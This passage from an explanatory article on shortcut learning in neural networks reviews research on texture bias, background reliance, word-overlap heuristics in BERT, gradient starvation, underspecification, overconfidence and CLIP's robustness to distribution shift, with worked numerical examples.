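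| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were cut into smaller pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

The two experiments can both be right, because the first measures which cue wins when texture and shape conflict, and the second measures whether the network still answers correctly without texture. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and in a normal picture of a cat the texture contributes 3 points to "cat" and the shape contributes 2. If the cat is given an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2. If the texture is removed instead, "cat" still wins, because it has 2 points and no other class has any. If every picture worked this way, the network would score as completely biased towards texture in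 the first experiment, even though removing texture would never change its answer.

The two teams also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a wall of bottles is a "bottle texture" even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so they would class some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture as local shape.

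The alterations also suppressed shape more than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that the finer shuffle left 18% of the shape information in a picture, while smoothing, at almost the same setting as in the experiment, left 52% of the texture information. The drop to 28% after shuffling and the drop to 80% after smoothing are therefore not comparable measures of reliance. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures is safer. After the finer shuffle, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. The network depended on intact local detail far more than people did, whether one calls that detail texture or shape.

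Most newer networks come closer to human performance, but their design doesn't explain all of the difference. ResNet-50 improved from 28% to 62% with a modern training procedure, while the more recent EfficientNet reached only 24%. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, came within a point of the human figure on the finer shuffle. Some of the improvement may be a side effect of training, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, because modern procedures often alter the training pictures, for example by masking out squares. This resembles shuffling enough to make shuffled pictures more familiar.

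The cues that networks rely on also depend on the field. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five data sets from each of three fields. Shuffling did the most damage on everyday photographs. Medical networks depended more on colour, although this varied between data sets and couldn't apply to greyscale chest X-rays. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended most on texture. A ploughed field seen from above has little besides texture to identify it, so texture is hardly a surface correlation in these images.

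### Animals, X-rays and sentences

Laboratory filters show which cues a network can depend on. To find out whether that dependence causes failures in practice, researchers need data in which a suspected cue changes while the correct answer stays the same.

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, come close to a controlled test of whether a network relies on the background, because each camera's background is fixed. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on other days and from nine new sites. The old and new sites were similar in region and mix of species, so they differed mainly in background, lighting and camera view.

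The error rate was 19.1% at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. If the background explained the whole difference, cropping each picture to the animal should remove most of it. Beery and colleagues also trained and tested a network on cropped pictures, and its error rate was 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping nearly halved the difference, from 21.9 points to 11.5, but the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. The crops contain some background, which may contribute to the remaining difference, but lighting and camera angle probably matter too. The test at familiar sites was also easy, because the training and test days alternated and the scenery hardly changed between them.

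Beery and colleagues also showed a commercial labelling service three photographs of cows. The service gave "cow" a confidence of 99% for one in a pasture. For two on a beach, "cow" wasn't among its top five labels, though "beach" was. These photographs illustrate the problem, but three are too few to show how common it is. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the sharp falls in accuracy in new regions to both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. A network can't name a species it has no label for, so not every failure in a new place is evidence of a shortcut.

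*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

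A hypothetical example shows how much such a cue can improve a program's results. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of the scans from the first show pneumonia but only 2% of those from the second. A program ignores the lungs and gives every scan from the first hospital the same high risk score and every scan from the second the same low one. Given one random patient with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, every scan would get the same score, and the figure would be 50%.

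Language gives the clearest evidence that a network has learned a specific shortcut. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that networks were using word overlap, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second. This rule works when "The artist and the student called the judge" is followed by "The student called the judge", but fails when "The judge called the lawyer" is followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

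The rule worked well on the standard training set, MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a network could handle them by learning another simple rule about words such as "not" rather than giving up the first rule.

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. Half fit the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half contradict it. They tested four language networks that had scored well on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best. The networks were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a network that was merely confused by unfamiliar sentences should score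 about the same, so a score near zero means that the network was consistently giving the answer the rule predicts.

BERT did somewhat better than the others on some kinds of sentence. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% of those that swapped subject and object. Yet other researchers had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. BERT therefore seems to have had the information this task needed but not used it. The failures became less severe when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training set. As with Jo and Bengio's filters, the networks could learn to do better once the simpler rule no longer fit the training data. These networks are much smaller than current language models, so the results don't establish how current models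 behave.

### What separates a shortcut from a legitimate cue?

Calling a rule a shortcut assumes that a different rule was intended, but the training data may not determine which one. In an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a network is trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or position, and each rule would work on held-out pictures of the same kind. A simple network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. People expect the rule to be about shape, but the paper acknowledges that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

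Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, take this further. They argue that many of the cues behind adversarial examples are real, predictive patterns in the data, which seem like errors only because people don't use them. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

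average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

A useful feature is robust if this agreement survives the worst small change δ that an adversary is allowed to make to each input:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

Suppose the first average is 0.3, and an adversary can shift f by 0.5 in either direction without visibly changing the picture. The second average is then −0.2. The feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an adversary can make it predict the wrong class. Standard training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust.

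To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to another class, then used that class as its label. A picture that anyone would still call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
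|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If the fixed rule turns every dog into "cat", a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. But the new network labelled 43.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so the nearly invisible alterations must have carried information that also helps to identify real cats. When the new class was random, slight changes to visible features may have contributed a little of the accuracy, but they can't explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

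Jo and Bengio took a network's sensitivity to tiny changes in a picture as a sign that it hadn't learned the concept. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the same sensitivity to the network using every signal that predicts the label, including signals that people can't see. On both views the network works differently from a person, but on the second it has learned real facts about the pictures, and anyone who wants it to ignore them has to build that preference into the training.

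The argument doesn't cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite some that don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates fragile features into small patterns that are entangled with an object's robust features and patterns that are independent artefacts of the data set. The first kind may be part of how the object looks, which would make it more likely than an artefact to appear in pictures from elsewhere.

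A feature can also predict the right answer in one data set but not in another. The hospital's metal token was predictive in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and anybody could see it, but it did not help predict pneumonia at a new hospital. Conversely, a tissue pattern too faint for a doctor to notice might indicate a tumour everywhere. In a system that has to be safe, a cue should be judged by whether it keeps its relation to the right answer throughout the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Texture, for example, may be a sound cue for satellite images of farmland but a poor one for identifying animals in fog.

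Developers can test whether a network relies on a suspected cue by collecting examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, as McCoy and colleagues did with word overlap. They have to think of the cue first, and deleting it from the data may not stop the network from relying on it. Amazon developed a tool for assessing job applicants that learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removing the applicants' names didn't solve the problem, because the tool could still infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

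## Why does training favour cues that fail elsewhere?

Training fits a network only to its examples. If a surface correlation predicts the training labels better than the intended concept does, relying on that correlation can be the best solution to the problem the developer set. A calculation with two features shows how badly that solution can fail.

### When the cue is the best answer

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common in its training pictures. The animal's shape is the core feature. It points to the right label 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden. The background is the surface cue. Grass points to "cow" and sand to "camel", which is right 95% of the time. For each animal, the shape and the background mislead independently of each other. The pictures then fall into four groups, according to which of the two cues point to the right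 label.

| Shape | Background | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

Shape and background disagree in 14% of the pictures, and the background is right in 68% of those (9.5% of all pictures). The best predictor therefore always gives the answer the background suggests. The shape affects only how confident the predictor should be, which is 99.4% when the two agree and 68% when they disagree.

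| How often the background is right | Best predictor on the training data | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

Training on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the predictor is already the best one for such pictures. A developer who compared the two rules on held-out pictures would also reject the one that uses shape, because it scores five points lower.

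Researchers have tested a close match to this example using Coloured MNIST, in which the MNIST digits are red or green. The network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained the same way on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test data.

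D'Amour, Heller and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the best predictor on those photographs would have to use the ink. It would lose that information in a clinic where the network is used before a doctor has judged the lesion.

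The cow example is harsher than most real tasks because it offers only one piece of evidence about the animal itself. Suppose the feet are a second core feature, also right 90% of the time and independent of the others. Any two of the three features now outweigh the third, so the best predictor takes a majority vote and is 98.1% accurate. If the background is later right only 5% of the time, the vote is still 81.9% accurate. A network that used all the evidence would be much less fragile, but training often produces a network that uses only some of it.

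### Simple features crowd out better ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which ignoring the more accurate features could only lower a network's score. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One was a simple feature, which separated the two classes with a single threshold but was only 95% accurate because of noise. The other 49 were complex features. Each identified the class perfectly, but the classes alternated in seven bands along its range, so a network needed six thresholds to use it.

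Six small networks trained on all 50 numbers scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple number among the examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the networks were relying on it alone. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple number, which shows that they could learn the complex ones. When trained on all 50 numbers, they scored at least 98.4% on their training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule without learning a rule that would handle new ones.

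A version with pictures placed a handwritten 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue. Combining several networks didn't solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network. Shah and colleagues also proved that training a network with one hidden layer on a simpler version of the data puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature.

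Unlike the cow example, these results show that training can produce a worse predictor even when the data support a better one. They are weaker evidence about how networks learn from photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the surface cues in real data are the simple ones. The image networks that Burgert and colleagues tested combined several cues, so the complete reliance on one cue in these experiments is probably an extreme case.

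### Gradient starvation

One reason a network may stop learning new features lies in the loss function. For two classes, the usual choice is

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the margin, the strength of the network's output in favour of the right label. The gradient of the loss determines how strongly an example pulls on the network's numbers during training, and for this loss the pull is 1/(1 + e^m). An example with a margin of 0 pulls with a strength of 0.5. At a margin of 4, the strength is 0.018, about 28 times less. If the network learns colour first and colour alone gives most examples a large margin, those examples hardly pull any more, and little remains to teach the network about shape. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect.

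*Gradient Starvation* gives a proof for two features in a simplified network whose output is linear in its parameters. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the network's final response to the weaker one, then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening one feature reduces what the network learns from the other. A small experiment shows the same thing in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. It had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly from left to right, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift let a straight line just separate them, it ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training and several standard adjustments didn't change this.

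If starvation is the cause, limiting the network's confidence in colour should let it learn more from shape. The researchers tested this by adding a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2) × ‖ŷ‖², where ŷ is the network's outputs on the training examples and λ sets the size of the penalty. Accuracy on the Coloured MNIST test rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The new network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the original network. But it was much less confident about colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it. The researchers chose the penalty's size using the test conditions, which a developer couldn't do for conditions that haven't occurred yet.

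Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature still predicts the label on new inputs, a network that learns little else is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

### Same test score, different failures

Sometimes neither the objective nor a preference for simplicity determines what the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only β − 1/D, not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, but about 23% of the population is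 infectious at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet to look for the same problem in neural networks. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. A second group of 30 networks, called BiT, started from the same large pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The altered pictures are from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

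| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. But every copy lost accuracy under pixelation, by 56 points on average. Copies typically differed from each other by 2 or 3 points, so chance in training explains the differences between them far better than the drop they shared.

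Two networks with the same accuracy may fail on different pictures. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some of that increase is unavoidable because networks that are wrong more often have more chances to disagree.

The same thing happened in networks intended for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

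Underspecification may also help explain why networks with the same accuracy on familiar tissue slides performed so differently at a new hospital. A test at the new hospital is evidence only about the particular network tested, so it has to be repeated if the developer retrains the network, even on the same data.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network that has learned the wrong cue may also give no warning when the cue fails. In the cow example, the best predictor assigns its answer a probability of 99.4% when shape and background agree, and on the training data it is right that often. If the background later points to the right label only 5% of the time, the predictor will still assign 99.4% when the two agree, but it will be right in only 32% of those cases.

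The design of many networks adds a separate problem, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) analyse in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

Its basic part, the ReLU unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The argument for growing confidence then has four steps:

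1. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions, with one linear rule in each.
2. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't return to it.
3. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards in a straight line, passes through finitely many regions and then stays in the last one for good.
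4. In that region, the score of class k is α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The lead of the top class grows in proportion to α, and the softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

With two classes and a lead of 0.5 × α, confidence rises from 62% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 10. The theorem fails only if two classes have identical linear rules in the region or x lies in one of a few exceptional directions. The argument holds even if the input resembles none of the classes.

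"Far away" here means numerically extreme, and pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a photograph of an unfamiliar animal. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real pictures. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another partly on noise that was altered each time to raise its confidence. The second network was trained to give all ten classes equal probability on that noise. The table shows the average confidence in the top class, which can't be lower than 10%.

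| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training that includes noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The ordinary network was less confident on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, but still far too confident, since neither the house numbers nor the noise belonged to any of its classes. Training on noise fixed this overconfidence for noise and mostly fixed it for house numbers, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. It had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble the training data are also the kind a deployed system is likely to receive.

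### Training against shortcuts

Group reweighting gives more weight during training to the groups on which the network does worst. In the cow example, the groups could be the 95% of pictures with the expected background and the 5% without it. A network that uses the background scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while one that uses the shape scores 90% on both. If training minimises the error in the worst group, it therefore favours shape.

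The method worked well on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which the network had to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. *Gradient Starvation* reports that ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% in the worst group. Group reweighting gave 91.8% overall and 87.8% in the worst group, but it requires someone to know which cue is misleading and label the groups accordingly. The penalty on large outputs doesn't need those labels and reached 83.2% in the worst group.

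Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead uses training data from several environments and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Suppose the background in the cow example is right 99% of the time in one country and 91% in another, while the shape is right 90% of the time in both. Grass is then stronger evidence for "cow" in the first country than in the second, but shape is equally strong evidence in both, so IRM should keep the shape and discard the background. If the background were right 95% of the time in both countries, IRM would have no basis for discarding it. On Coloured MNIST, where colour is more reliable in one part of the training data than in the other, IRM scored 67.1% on the test.

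In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) propose a method that needs neither groups nor environments. They assume that shortcuts are simple enough for a very small network to learn. If a small network does almost as well as a large one, the developer should suspect a shortcut. On another set of coloured digits, the large network scored 99.9% and the small one came within 2.9 points of that. The large network scored only 38.4% on ordinary digits.

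The small network can also guide the training of the large one. Each example gets the weight

w = 1 − (the small network's probability for the right label),

so examples that the small network finds easy count for little. If it has learned only the background in the cow example, pictures with the expected background get a weight of 0.05 and the others 0.95. The total weights of the two groups are then equal (0.95 × 0.05 on each side), so in the weighted data the background is right half the time and the shape still 90%. The large network has every reason to learn the shape. But if the small network could also learn the shape, the weights would make both features useless.

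Dagaev and colleagues tested this on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with an artificial marker in 30% of the pictures. The weights from the small network separated marked from unmarked pictures with about 91% accuracy. Weights from a large network were 70% accurate, no better than calling every picture unmarked. Training with the small network's weights improved accuracy on pictures with misleading markers but slightly reduced it on other pictures. The method assumes that the intended concept is hard to learn, which won't be true of every task.

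Developers who know where the useful information is can build that knowledge into the network. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) discusses driving networks that learn to repeat their previous action, because a human driver's actions rarely change from one moment to the next. A car with such a network may stop at a red light and never start again. The paper's method gives the network an extra input, a rough answer computed from the most recent camera image alone.

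In a small experiment, Wen and colleagues showed that an extra input can determine how a network behaves outside its training range. They trained networks on the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x for x between 0 and 1, where it is close to 1.5x⁴ + 2x, and tested them between 1 and 2, where the curves separate. A network given x⁵ as an extra input followed the true curve, with a typical error of 0.24. One given x⁴ followed the other curve, and its error against the true curve was 9.06, even though both networks had fitted the training data equally well.

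### A controlled comparison with plain training

Many of these successes come from data with a known, planted cue. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar data. It used seven image datasets, each divided into several domains, such as photographs and cartoons or different camera-trap sites. It held out one domain at a time for testing and gave every method the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts. The comparison required training 45,900 networks.

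The results depended on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings. They chose them by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains, which is normally the only option a developer has, and, for comparison, by using pictures from the test domain. The table includes CORAL and MMD, each of which had the best average under one of these two choices. Both methods try to make the network's internal features statistically alike across domains.

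| Method | Coloured MNIST, settings from training domains | Coloured MNIST, settings from test domain | Average of all seven, settings from training domains | Average of all seven, settings from test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group reweighting | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
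| MMD | 51.8% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% |

No method beat the average of plain training by more than one point. IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST was almost 12 points when the settings were chosen using the test domain, but it disappeared when they were chosen using the training domains. The cow example suggests that this happens because the rule that follows the background scores higher in the training domains, so choosing settings by that score favours the shortcut again.

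The comparison is weaker evidence against group reweighting than it seems, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the domains as groups, whereas the CelebA experiment used groups based on the misleading cue. If the two countries in the cow example are the groups, a model that follows the background scores at least 91% in each, while one that follows the shape scores 90%. Even a method that optimises only for the worst group would therefore favour the background. The study shows that reweighting by domain didn't help on these collections, but it didn't test how well reweighting works when somebody has identified the cue.

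Plain training also performed better than in earlier studies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, tuned it carefully and randomly varied the crop and colours of the training pictures. They describe such variation as removing features. For example, a network that sees the same object in many colours can't rely on colour. This helps if the developer happens to vary a cue that later changes, but varying colour would hurt if colour helped define the object.

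More recent work repeats the finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes plain training as "hard to beat" and cites similar results on WILDS and in federated learning, where several organisations train a network without pooling their data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the same result as its reason for a controlled comparison of methods that combine several kinds of input.

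*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of a picture, describes a move away from extracting robust features from a small training set. Newer methods start with a network already trained on a huge collection of web pictures and try to preserve what it has learned while adapting it to the task.

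## Do larger models and broader training data remove the problem?

A developer who can't name the misleading cue in advance could make the training data so varied that no such cue works throughout it. The main evidence for this strategy comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text and published in 2021. CLIP labels a picture by finding the written description that fits it best, such as "a photo of a dog", so researchers can test it on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's own examples.

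### Effective robustness

A network that does well on shifted pictures may simply be better at everything, since accuracy on shifted pictures tends to rise in a line with accuracy on ordinary ones. Effective robustness removes this general advantage:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts.

One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2% on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 56.0%, so its effective robustness there was about 6 points. The advantage was much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes. According to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), an ImageNet-trained network that scores 68% on the original test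 should score roughly 14% on the drawings. CLIP scored 42.3%, despite its lower score on the original test.

CLIP trained on more pictures than earlier networks, learned from text instead of fixed labels, and used a contrastive loss function, which rewards matching each picture to its own text. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied these factors separately and found that none of them explained the large gain in robustness, but that changing the source of the training pictures made a substantial difference. Networks of different sizes and designs had similar effective robustness if they learned from the same distribution, so a larger network may score higher on both tests without closing the gap between its scores.

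This evidence supports broader data over larger models, but it doesn't show how the data helped. Varied photographs might teach a network to recognize a dog in any form, or the web data might already include many drawings of dogs, in which case ImageNet-Sketch was not unfamiliar to CLIP.

### Drawings in the training data

The simplest version of the second explanation is that CLIP was trained on the test pictures. OpenAI's training data aren't public, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web pictures that others have used to train versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP was right on up to 69% of the drawings that had duplicates in the collection, but on only 35% of those with nothing similar in it.

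To test how much such pictures mattered, the team removed them and trained CLIP again. They measured similarity with another CLIP network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that was even more similar to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the line's prediction. Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

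But the deletion left many drawings in the training set. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the most similar sketches of dogs were gone, but sketches of cats and chairs remained. CLIP could have used those to learn how drawings differ from photographs, and used photographs to learn what dogs look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore tried to remove all renditions, which include sketches, paintings and clip art.

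They labelled 19,000 random web pictures by hand, mainly by whether each picture preserved fine texture, and used most of these labels to train a network to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the web collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures, with and without renditions. The table shows average accuracy on several test sets, from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind.

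| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Its remaining accuracy of 17.8% may still be too high. The sorting network was set so that 98% of the pictures it accepted as photographs in a validation test were photographs, so the training set could have included about a million pictures that were not.

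CLIP did transfer something from photographs to drawings, since it scored better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time with hundreds of classes. The more photographs a network had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy. Together with the 2023 result, this suggests that a network needs to have seen plenty of drawings, though none of them has to be close to the one it is classifying.

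On shifted photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, the network trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on everything. That fits the same explanation, because 57 million web photographs will include many odd angles and cluttered rooms.

These networks learned from far fewer pictures than the largest ones do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales, because the relative loss on renditions stayed about the same between 4 million and 57 million training pictures. Their expectation is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. Broad data leaves developers with fewer unfamiliar conditions, but the remaining ones are harder to list because few people know what a web-sized training set contains.

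### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Blur, noise and compression damage are common in web pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests networks trained on the web with unfamiliar inputs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions that the web was unlikely to contain:

- mosaic, which replaces each tile of the picture with a piece of another picture of similar colour;
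- vertical lines, which redraw the picture as short line segments;
- glitches, which shift parts of the picture sideways and separate its colours;
- a checkerboard of strongly brightened and darkened squares;
- geometric shapes laid over the picture, from 150 to 1,000 of them;
- stickers, which are small patches of other pictures, from 100 to 1,200 of them.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 pictures in each of 16 categories, such as "dog" and "boat", which gave about 131,000 test pictures. They then tested 58 models.

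Nobody can prove that these models had never seen anything similar, but Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence that they had not. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard statistical measure of how much two picture collections differ, was about 70 between LAION-C and the web pictures, compared with about 40 between ImageNet-C and the web pictures. LAION-C was also harder for the models, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a distortion can be difficult without being unfamiliar.

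For comparison, 19 students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened cabin, with a bonus for good performance. In each trial, they saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives the accuracy of the students and four models, averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large networks trained on tens of millions of pictures, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

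| Viewer | Mosaic | Lines | Glitches | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
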